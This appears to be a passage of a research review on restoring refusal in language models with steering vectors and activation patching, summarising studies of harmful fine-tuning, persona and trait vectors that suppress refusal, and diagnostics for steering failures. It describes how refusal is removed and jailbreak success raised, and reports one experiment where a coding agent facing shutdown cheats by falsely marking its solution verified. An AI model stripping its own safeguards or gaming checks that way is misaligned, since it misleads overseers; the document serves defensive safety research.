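*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes close to a best case for repair along one direction. The researchers scored each connection between a model's components by how much it contributed to the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, then disabled the 3,000 highest-scoring connections. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 93.8% to 20.3%, and the refusal log-odds at the end of the prompt (positive when the model is more likely to refuse than not) fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Disabling random sets of 3,000 connections left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70.

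Next, they restored the projection at layer 15 to its clean value at every token of the prompt and changed nothing else. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the loss. Copying the whole clean state at layer 15 recovered all of it, as it must when the later weights are unchanged.

This success was likely because the researchers had chosen the connections for their effect on this projection, so most of the damage lay along the direction they restored. They also gave each token its own clean value instead of using one value for all tokens. To get these values for a fine-tuned model, a developer would have to run the original model alongside it on every prompt. The 94.2% is a change in log-odds at the end of the prompt, not a refusal rate in generated replies.

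Refusal lost through harmful fine-tuning was much harder to restore. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful examples. They used LoRA, which learns a small update to selected weight matrices. Training on 100 examples cut every model's refusal rate from above 0.9 to at most 0.06. They then added the clean model's refusal direction back over various bands of consecutive layers, using four strengths and two rules for writing it.

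The best setting on Llama-3.1-8B brought the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 37%, compared with 92% in the clean model. A Qwen setting reached 98%, compared with 99% in the clean model, but the steered model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, all of which the clean model had answered. These settings could cover several layers, so the Llama result is stronger evidence against single-layer steering than if they had been limited to one.

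Changing a single layer could still restore refusal. Lee and colleagues ran the clean and damaged models side by side on the same text and copied the clean model's whole state at one layer into the damaged model, for the prompt and every generated token. On Llama, copying at layer 12 restored almost no refusal, but copying at layer 15 raised refusal to between 0.77 and 0.91, and copying at layer 18 raised it to at least 0.90.

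They then tested how much of that effect one direction could reproduce. They took the difference between the clean and damaged states on 40 harmful prompts and found the direction that accounts for most of it. They added back either the part along that direction or the rest of the difference. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Model, weights trained, layer | Whole difference | One direction | Everything else |
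|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention and MLP, layer 18 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention and MLP, layer 26 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, layer 22 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 17 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On OLMo-2-13B, one direction accounted for nearly the whole repair. On the Llama model with only its attention weights trained, neither part of the repair did much alone, but together they brought refusal to 0.93. This is the result we would expect from the hidden-coordinate problem when refusal depends on several directions at once. The test had two advantages over ordinary steering: it used the direction that best summarised the damage, which is not necessarily the refusal direction, and it set the amount separately for each prompt. The table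 covers only four fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how common the OLMo pattern is.

The damaged models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the clean model's activations and applied it unchanged after the attack. With 100 training examples, its AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. But its accuracy at the original threshold was 0.60 or less in 49 of 72 tests, and the threshold failed more often where the scores had moved further. Along the classifier's direction, the attack therefore looks more like a shift in the scores than a reversal of their order.

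This is weaker evidence about refusal than it might seem, because base models without safety training separated the same kinds of prompts almost as well. The classifier was probably detecting what the prompt was about. Its direction may also differ from the safety direction, along which the order of the prompts could have reversed. The surviving information might still help decide which prompts to steer, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

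### Steering before or after the cause

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers had to infer where the damage was. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instead removed refusal with a steering vector, so they knew exactly where the change entered. They contrasted system prompts that told the model to answer everything in full with others that told it to be evasive. The difference in mean activations gave them a compliant-persona vector, which they added at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests. They then tried several repairs, with these refusal rates in percent:

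| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, plus refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, plus refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, plus refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
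| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Same, with persona direction ablated at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a late gate, which blocks the expression of refusal after the model has computed it. Part of this pattern follows from the design. Layers 14 and 18 come before the injection, and ablating the persona direction at layer 18 cannot remove a vector that arrives at layer 20. The ablation at layer 20 comes immediately after the addition. If v is the unit persona direction and β the dose, it gives

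(h + βv) − ((h + βv) · v)v = h − (h · v)v

The dose β has disappeared, leaving the unsteered activation without its natural persona component. The 96.8% therefore shows only that Llama refuses normally without that component. Zhong and Li injected the persona vector at only one layer. If they had injected it at layer 10, ablation might have restored refusal at much earlier layers.

On Llama, ablating the persona vector at layer 22, two layers after the injection, still gave a strong repair, but ablating it at layer 24 was only about half as effective. The layers between the injection and the ablation had presumably used the vector to produce changes along other directions, which the ablation did not remove.

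The 2.6% result at layer 14 is also not clear evidence that steering before the cause cannot work, because the early addition seems to have damaged the replies in some other way. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of the Llama replies in that condition as unsafe, but a second automated judge gave them an average harmfulness of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a third found almost no usable harmful information. Ablating the persona direction at layer 22 restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% when the refusal direction was also present from layer 14. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure.

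Adding the refusal direction at layer 22 restored some refusal, and on Qwen the rate returned to its original level. None of 50 harmless prompts triggered a refusal. But the recovery was less complete than the refusal rates suggest. Qwen gave harmful answers to 16.9% of requests, up from 5.1% before steering. With both late additions on Llama, Llama Guard classified at least 29% of replies as unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase. One reason the repair was partial is that most of the persona vector was perpendicular to the refusal direction that Zhong and Li used to counter it. At layer 20, the cosine between the two directions was −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen.

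Lee and colleagues' work on fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that the position of the cause matters. After finding that a clean state at layer 15 restored refusal in Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the harmful training. Refusal still fell to between 0.00 and 0.01, so training could remove it by changing only later layers.

In the new damaged model, copying the clean state at layer 15 changed nothing, because the frozen layers were already computing that state. Copying it at layers 18, 21 or 24 also left refusal near zero. Refusal returned only when Lee and colleagues copied the clean state at layer 27 or 28. They say the damage relocates, meaning that when training cannot change one set of layers, it removes the same behaviour by changing later ones. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, the recovery point stayed at layer 15.

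They also tested the relocated damage in the other direction, by copying the newly damaged model's state into the clean model at layer 28. This cut refusal to zero, whereas copying the state of a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal between 0.78 and 0.85. In the other five models, the recovery point after freezing was 2 to 9 layers above the frozen part.

Two models can therefore lose refusal after training on the same data but need repair at different layers. In the Llama with frozen layers, restoring the clean projection at layer 21 would be unlikely to work, since restoring even the complete clean state there failed. The weights that remove refusal are in later layers. Steering beyond any value found in the clean model might still restore refusal, but Lee and colleagues did not try this on that model.

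### Refusal that returns while the edit stays

A behaviour can also return without anyone reversing the change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to suppress the refusal direction. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.06. Supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset then raised it to 0.61, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The same training hardly changed refusal in unedited models (0.90 before, 0.94 after), so the recovery was specific to models that had lost the behaviour.

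Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the replies, left refusal at 0.07. Glass and colleagues caution that this training and the supervised training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that one method is more likely to restore refusal. They suspect that the refusals in the supervised data trained the behaviour more directly.

Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including some runs with an edit for shorter answers. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but these changes were nearly perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed, with a mean cosine of 0.071. The little that the matrices regained along the edited direction therefore responded mostly to different inputs than before.

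Glass and colleagues infer that the models found another route to refusal, but they did not trace it or ablate the direction again to see whether the recovered refusals still depended on it. In the three Llama models, the edit removed the direction fully, and refusal recovered to between 0.45 and 0.63. In the other two models, the edit only weakened the direction. Refusal recovered to 0.86 in Qwen3-14B and to 0.62 in SOLAR-10.7B, slightly above SOLAR's original 0.60. Some of the recovery in these two models may have used what remained of the direction.

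If refusal does work through a different mechanism after fine-tuning, a low projection along the old direction is poor evidence that the behaviour is missing. A repair could then also succeed without undoing the original damage.

Lee and colleagues tried to undo the damage itself by comparing the weights of the clean and damaged models and removing the two strongest components of the change from each affected matrix. After short attention-only training, this restored refusal rates to between 0.76 and 1.00 on four models, while removing two random components never raised the rate above 0.26. The repair worked less well when they trained more of Llama's matrices for longer, restoring an average refusal rate of only 0.34 after eight passes through the data. It failed completely when they designed the training to spread the change over many components, because two components were then too small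 a part of the cause.

### What separated the repairs that worked

Steering restored the behaviour most clearly when it acted at or after the point where the loss entered the computation, and before later layers had spread or repeated it. SPECTRA fits this pattern if the shortfall did begin before layer 13. Lee and colleagues' frozen Llama is the counterexample, because the weights that caused the loss came after most of the layers where one might steer.

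Whether restoring one direction worked also depended on the type of damage. It worked when the researchers had chosen damage that lay along that direction, and apparently also in OLMo-2-13B, but not in Llama after harmful fine-tuning. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases in advance, but if the original model is available, researchers can distinguish them by testing whether one direction can reproduce the effect of the whole clean state.

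Repairs that varied the amount of steering for each prompt generally caused less over-refusal than repairs that used the same amount for every prompt. Zhong and Li's late additions were an exception, as they used the same amount throughout and produced no false refusals. However, that test used only 50 easy harmless prompts, and the model was being steered towards compliance at the same time.

Chhabra et al., Lee et al., Zhong and Li, and Glass et al. all used open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Zhong and Li note that larger models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) may behave differently. Lee et al. used a single source of harmful examples and never more than 100 at a time. The experiments tested whether models refuse written requests, not how they act when using tools.

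None of these studies started from a refusal projection that had measurably turned negative, so they also don't test whether steering at one layer can repair a sign flip.

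## How else do steering vectors fail, and how can the causes be told apart?

Steering vectors also fail in models that nobody has fine-tuned or attacked, so a failed repair isn't enough to show that something upstream has changed. The linear approximation of the refusal margin helps to separate the possible causes. Adding αr changes the margin by about

Δm = α(w · r)

The gain, w · r, is the weight that later layers give to the safety direction. An upstream sign flip changes the projection, which depends on the output of earlier layers, but several of the failures below involve the gain, which depends on how later layers process the added vector. The approximation treats w as fixed. In a real network, w varies with the prompt and the dose, so the gain can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, negative on nearly all of them, or close to zero.

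### Opposite effects on some inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a vector can work on average but still shift behaviour in the wrong direction on particular inputs, which the paper calls anti-steerable. The study used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference-in-means vector computed from pairs of examples with and without a behaviour. According to Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, the share of anti-steerable examples ranged from 3% to 50% in the affected combinations of model, dataset and layer.

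Tan and colleagues attributed the problem to spurious correlations. Suppose, for example, that the training examples are multiple-choice questions whose wanted answer is usually A. The vector will then partly mean "choose A", and it will push the model the wrong way when the wanted answer is B.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looks for predictors of unreliable steering that can be measured before steering. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs were closer in direction to their average, measured by cosine similarity. It was also more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were better separated along the steering vector.

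An invented example shows why agreement among training pairs should matter. If two thirds of the pairs differ by +3 along some line and the rest by −3, the average difference is +1. That average has the right sign for most inputs, but a third would need a push in the opposite direction.

Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others. So rewording the examples is unlikely to help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple an approximation of such behaviours.

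These checks would probably miss an upstream sign flip. If fine-tuning moved every harmful prompt below the harmless ones by a similar amount, the differences computed on the fine-tuned model would still point in similar directions, and the two groups would still separate well. Only a comparison with the original model would show that the groups had swapped places.

### Vectors that are reversed as a whole

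Torop and colleagues found steering vectors that detect their concept very well but push the model the wrong way on average. They studied five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking and myopia (favouring the short term). For individual attention heads in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the head's outputs on text with and without each concept. They kept the vectors that separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness. Then they steered one head at a time at more than 40 strengths, discarding those that damaged the output.

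Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors, which suppress a concept when added and promote it when subtracted, in all 15 combinations of model and concept. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as steering strength increased. They selected the three strongest cases from each combination, so the 45 examples show that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are.

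A signal of a concept can also suppress that concept. For example, the power drawn by an air conditioner is a good sign that a room is hot, but increasing it cools the room. A head could likewise respond to a concept by writing something that later layers use to suppress it. This is only a possible explanation, and Torop and colleagues present their measurements as a way to diagnose inversion, not to explain it.

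Their test needs no generated text. They steer one head and measure how the outputs of later heads move along those heads' own concept vectors. An ordinary vector shifts these outputs as if the concept were present, while an inverted vector shifts them as if it were absent. The sign of the average response across the later heads correctly classified 81% of the 90 selected vectors (45 inverted, 45 ordinary).

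They then used the score to improve inference-time intervention, a method that picks the heads whose vectors best separate the text and steers them all with the same sign. Reversing the sign for heads with a negative score improved results in 27 of 30 experiments on generated text, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all on Qwen. These gains suggest that inverted vectors are common enough to matter in practice, since the standard method had been picking heads whose vectors steered the model the wrong way.

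A reversed vector and a flipped activation call for different repairs. In the following invented cases, the dose is 4 in each row:

| Case | Projection of a harmful prompt | Gain | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working model and vector | +4 | +1 | +4 |
| Flipped activation | −3 | +1 | +4 |
| Reversed vector | +4 | −0.5 | −2 |

If the activation is flipped, adding the steering vector still pushes it towards refusal, even where the ordering problem or the hidden-coordinate problem stops this from restoring the behaviour. Subtracting the vector would push the activation further from refusal, taking the projection from −3 to −7. Subtraction helps when the vector itself is reversed, because the activation is then where it should be and adding the vector pushes it the wrong way.

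An inverted vector is easy to confuse with one recomputed after harmful prompts have fallen below harmless ones. Both separate the prompts well and reduce refusal when added. A developer can tell them apart by projecting the clean model's activations onto the vector. If the vector is inverted, harmful prompts would score above harmless ones in the clean model too. If it was recomputed after a flip, they would score below.

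### A small component that does most of the damage

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) also report wrong-signed vectors in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, but their results suggest a different fault. They built CAA vectors for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. By their measure, the vector had the wrong sign in at least one model for every task except sentiment. Adding the refusal vector lowered refusal of harmful requests from 78% to 36–44% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 24–52% on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer.

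Azizi and colleagues explain this through curvature. They start from a loss L, the negative log-probability of a first word that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't". They then estimate the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the steering vector v:

H = ∇²ᵥ L

Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, in absolute value, are what they call sharp directions. Along these, later layers turn a small change in the vector into a large change in the output, and the effect varies erratically from prompt to prompt. If P projects onto the 15 sharpest directions, the corrected vector is

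v′ = v − Pv

The removed part is typically only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the corrected vector still has a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. Removing it still raised refusal to 88 to 98% on Qwen and 74 to 76% on Llama, above the unsteered rates. Across refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on generated text.

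The corrected refusal vector points almost the same way as the original, so most of the original cannot have been reversed. Subtracting an inverted vector would have increased refusal. At layer 10 of Qwen, subtracting the original vector lowered refusal from 78% without steering to 68%, which confirms that it was not inverted. Adding the original vector also lowered refusal, while adding the corrected one raised it to 98%. Steering with both signs is therefore an easy way to distinguish inversion from disruption.

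Tests in the opposite direction support this reading. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted vectors to make Qwen comply with harmful requests, the corrected vector produced non-refusals in 80% of cases and the original in 68%. Subtracting only the sharp part produced full compliance in 2% of cases and incoherent partial answers in 40%. The sharp part therefore seems to disrupt the model whether it is added or subtracted.

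The main claim about sharp directions relies on a weaker measure than the refusal rates in generated text, which include an unsteered baseline. Azizi and colleagues counted an input as anti-steered if, under steering, the unwanted first word was more likely than the wanted one. Their formula, as written, doesn't subtract the difference between the two words in the unsteered model. Sharp directions scored 53 to 100%, but random vectors also scored 60 to 86% in most conditions, so a score in that range may only mean that the model already favoured the unwanted word.

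These refusal vectors also differ from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, with cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.20. If one vector built from refusal examples fails, the others might therefore still work.

### Responses that change character with the dose

Lengthening a steering vector can change which task it steers a model towards, although developers usually expect it to strengthen the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructs a vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different lengths, with only one task at each length. He also constructs two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

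The hypothesis in Hewitt's title is that directions in activation space stand for concepts. People often also assume that a concept's strength corresponds to length along its direction, and that adding vectors combines their concepts. His two constructions each break one of these assumptions.

Normalisation is one reason why a larger dose may not simply strengthen the same effect. Later components receive a rescaled copy of h + αr, so increasing the dose rotates their input towards r. If an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to r, a dose of 5 gives the sum a cosine of 0.45 with r, a dose of 10 gives 0.71, and a dose of 40 gives 0.97. At high enough doses, the input is almost entirely the vector. Later layers therefore receive a different mixture of the original activation and the vector at each dose, and they can respond to each mixture differently.

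One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because he found them by gradient descent with an objective that rewarded the chosen behaviour and penalised other changes to the model's output. Difference-in-means vectors might not behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that learned vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. He accepts that some directions may be linear.

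His reply shows that the objection is imprecise, but not how often the problem occurs. The constructions prove that a network can process one direction in very different ways, but he searched for vectors with exactly that property. For a difference-in-means refusal vector, it makes sense to test a range of steering strengths instead of extrapolating from one.

The result also limits the ordering argument, which depends on the probability of refusal never falling as the projection rises. If it does fall, some dose might make a model refuse harmful prompts and not harmless ones even after the two groups' projections have crossed. Finding that dose would take a search, and there's no reason to expect the same dose to work on other prompts. A curve measured on the clean model may not hold for the changed model, because adding the same vector to different activations gives different mixtures.

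### Directions that can be read but not used

A classifier can find a direction that predicts a failure even when steering along that direction doesn't correct it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B. The test focused on errors the model could avoid, where it answered the question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but answered wrongly in another, usually after long reasoning.

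At its best layer, a linear classifier distinguished these errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing them from other kinds of error was harder. The classifier reached 71.6%, when always guessing the larger class would have given 66.7%. (Liu's abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the detailed results give 62.3% for that measure.)

Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The configurations included vectors from mean differences, vectors from the classifier, steering at several layers at once and steering in up to five dimensions. When Liu chose the vector according to the type of error detected in the activation, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A vector for errors in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

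In the conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38 to 56% of answers, so the interventions did reach the model's output. But the vectors for avoidable errors and for errors in general damaged 2 to 3.6 times as many answers as they corrected. As a control, Liu steered refusal with the same code and found a significant effect (p = 0.008), so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure.

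Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering at all. About 88% of the error vectors' squared length lay along one direction shared by every error type in the study. Ablating the direction for the avoidable errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ablating ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. A small non-linear network trained to edit the activations did somewhat better, correcting 140 answers and damaging 104, for a net gain of 2.8 points.

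Liu also proposes overlap with the common error direction as a warning sign, because the refusal direction scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, while the medical error vectors scored about 0.12. But a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score close to 1, and it wouldn't steer anything. Low overlap is therefore no evidence that a direction will work, though high overlap may still predict failure.

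Steering may also fail because the signal appears too late. At the end of the prompt, the classifier could distinguish the avoidable errors from the others with only 54.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance, so most of the signal appeared while the model was writing. A direction computed at the end of an answer may indicate that the reasoning has gone wrong without giving a way to prevent it. Liu used such signals to filter finished answers. Withholding those that a related classifier rated least reliable raised accuracy on the remaining 60% of test questions by 5.5 points.

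*Emotion steering moves cheat*, an online post, describes a similar gap in an agent, but the evidence is much weaker. The post covers only one 2-billion-parameter model, and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written or edited with language models. In the test, the model has failed a coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified.

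The post describes classifiers trained on the model's replies to predict cheating. Subtracting their directions from the activations at every token changed the cheating rate by at most about 10 percentage points in five of six tests, according to both automated judges. With 30 to 50 runs per condition, a single test could have missed an effect of 20 points. A different direction, computed from stories about agents acting with or without authorisation, did change the behaviour. In one scenario, subtracting it reduced cheating from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised cheating to 72%.

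The author concludes that adding directions works while suppressing them doesn't. But the experiment changed both the type of intervention and the source of the direction, so either could explain the difference. The two judges also agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating (κ = 0.44, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). At most, the study adds an example of a direction that predicts a behaviour but doesn't control it.

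### Steering that works without restoring the natural state

A vector can also produce the right behaviour through a computation that the model doesn't normally use. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a case where they could check the computation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. If the model used that representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

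It did so in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for equally constrained edits elsewhere in the activation. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

They compared this edit with a function vector, a kind of steering vector that averages the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts demonstrating a task. Under the first set of rules, the function vector produced the target state in 64.3% of held-out cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. The two interventions would have looked much alike if judged only by their outputs.

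Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks: putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. They ran each model on examples with shuffled answers, which hide the task, and on the same examples with correct answers. If steering recreates the model's natural state, copying that state from the correct run into the shuffled run should work too. Copying the last token's activation at the steered layer alone gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying it at that layer and every later one.

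The effective vectors were also 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two runs in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At those lengths, they produced 54% of the reference improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they had little effect at the natural length.

The copied activation may have failed partly because of where Shih and colleagues copied it. They copied it only at the last token and at an early layer, block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. At that depth, much of the information about the task may still have been at the tokens of the examples, and later heads would collect it from there. Denoising can fail in the same way, since a patch at one position can do little even when the clean run contains everything needed. Shih and colleagues also chose settings where steering worked well, so these two cases are weak evidence about steering in general.

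Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a larger but less direct test that supports the same conclusion. It uses sparse autoencoders to analyse steering vectors for 950 concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. These networks break an activation into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The feature for the intended concept was among a vector's 20 strongest in at most 0.4% of cases. The low rate could also mean that the autoencoder divides up concepts differently from the people who labelled them.

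Steering can still be useful to a developer who wants refusals and doesn't care how the model arrives at them. But, as with Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering, a restored behaviour is poor evidence that the vector has undone the upstream change. The result also needs a control, because the large vector's direction may matter less than its size. In Shih and colleagues' tests, Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task, while Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same length.

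### Side effects on refusal

Steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

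The likely mechanism follows from the geometry. Adding a trait vector v at dose α changes the refusal projection by

Δp = α(v · r)

where r is the refusal direction. A trait vector that points partly against r therefore lowers the projection on every prompt. In five of the six models, the cosine between v and r had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on attack success, so vectors that pointed more strongly against refusal made attacks succeed more often. The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, showed no such relationship.

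The risk from a vector was hard to predict from its name. Sycophancy vectors made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems made the models more resistant to them.

The loss of safety may be hard to see on plain requests. Without an attack, steering typically changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 points, but with simple attack templates the increase often exceeded 30. A refusal threshold can explain this. Suppose the model refuses when the projection is above +1, and a harmful prompt has a projection of +4. A trait vector or an attack that lowers the projection by 2 leaves it at +2, so the model still refuses. Together they lower it to 0, and the model complies.

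Steering to reduce over-refusal has the same drawback. Subtracting a refusal vector makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests, but it also moves harmful requests closer to the refusal threshold, so a weaker attack can get them past it. Joad and colleagues found nearly the same trade-off along every refusal direction they tried.

For other traits, the cost may be avoidable. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

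v′ = v − (v · r)r

The corrected vector no longer changes the refusal projection at the layer where it is added. The correction reportedly reduced the vectors' effect on attack success consistently, which supports the proposed mechanism better than the correlation does. It can't protect aspects of refusal that depend on other directions, and later layers may still turn the rest of the vector into a change along r. It also doesn't help when steering is meant to reduce refusal, because it would remove the intended effect.

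### Measurements that separate the causes

In most of these failures, a developer adds a refusal vector and the model still complies, so refusal rates at one dose can't distinguish the causes. Measuring the projections of harmful and harmless prompts on both models takes the least compute, so it is a good place to start. It needs only one forward pass per prompt and no generated text. A sweep of doses from negative to positive then shows whether adding the vector raises or lowers refusal, provided that someone looks at individual prompts as well as the average.

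A random control vector should match the steering vector's length and be added at the same layer and positions. If it has a similar effect, the result depends more on the vector's length than on its direction. The test also needs harmless prompts, because a repair that makes the model refuse everything looks perfect on harmful ones. A denoising patch, which copies the clean run's activations into the changed run, tests whether the clean state restores refusal where the vector does not.

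The table gives the pattern that each cause should produce for a refusal vector. The denoising entries assume that the changed run has lost refusal. In the last row, the changed run is the one with the unrelated trait vector. Most entries follow from the mechanisms above, and none of these studies tried the full set of measurements on models with known faults. Causes can also occur together, so a single matching entry isn't enough to diagnose a failure.

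| Cause | Projection before steering | Dose-response on clean and changed models | Random vector of equal norm | Harmless prompts | Denoising patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream sign flip | Harmful prompts positive in the clean run, negative in the changed run | Refusal rises with dose on both, but needs a larger dose on the changed model | Little effect | Refused no later than harmful ones if the groups have crossed | Restores refusal at layers after the cause, not before it |
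| Opposite effects on some inputs | Groups often overlap, even in the clean run | Rises on average but falls for some prompts, on both models | No consistent effect | Also respond in both directions | Can restore refusal on prompts where the vector backfires |
| Reversed vector | Harmful above harmless in the clean run | Falls when added and rises when subtracted, on both models | No similar reversal | Refused less often as the dose rises | Can restore refusal although adding the vector reduces it |
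| Sharp component | Harmful above harmless in the clean run | Refusal can fall with either sign; removing the component corrects this | Usually less disruptive | Replies may also become erratic | Can restore refusal without the disruption |
| Non-linear response | No characteristic pattern | Changes direction, or produces another behaviour, at certain doses; these may differ between models | May also change behaviour at large norms | May change behaviour at different doses | Can restore refusal without a choice of dose |
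| Readable but unused direction | Separates the groups, and may change sign | Flat, or general damage, on both models | Similar to the steering vector if the curve is flat | Little change, or general damage | Whole clean state can restore refusal; its part along the direction does not |
| Push unlike the natural state | No characteristic pattern | Flat at the natural size, rising only at much larger doses | May work too, as may other structured vectors | At risk of over-refusal from the large dose | One layer and position may restore little although steering works |
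| Side effect of a trait vector | Normal until the trait vector enters, then lower on all prompts | Refusal falls as the trait dose rises | No consistent effect on refusal | Refused less often | Restores refusal at or after the layer where the trait vector enters |

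## What do denoising and noising show in activation patching?

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. A projection or a classifier can show that two runs differ at some site, while patching tests whether that difference affects the behaviour. Denoising copies from the clean run, which shows the safety behaviour, into the changed run, which has lost it. Noising copies from the changed run into the clean run.

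### The procedure and the score

The two runs should differ in one respect only. For a refusal lost to an adversarial suffix, the clean prompt could be a harmful request followed by neutral text, and the changed prompt the same request followed by a suffix of equal length. The procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* then has these steps:

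1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the changed prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the changed prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at one token position, with the stored clean value.
4. Let all later components compute from the new value, and record the output.
5. Repeat for the other sites of interest.

The output measure is usually a logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For refusal, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, take the highest logit among words that begin a refusal and subtract the highest among words that begin a compliant answer. The restoration score puts the patched run on a scale between the other two:

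restoration score = (patched − changed) / (clean − changed)

Suppose the refusal word has a logit of 12 in the clean run and the compliance word has 7, a difference of +5. In the changed run the logits are 6 and 14, a difference of −8. After a patch they are 9 and 10, a difference of −1. The score is (−1 + 8) / (5 + 8) = 7/13, or about 0.54. The patch has recovered just over half of the drop, although the model still favours compliance. A score below 0 means the patch pushed the model further from refusal than it was in the changed run, and a score above 1 means the patch overshot the clean run.

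For noising, the matching quantity is the share of the difference that the patch destroys, (clean − patched) / (clean − changed).

### Two prompts in one model, or two models on one prompt

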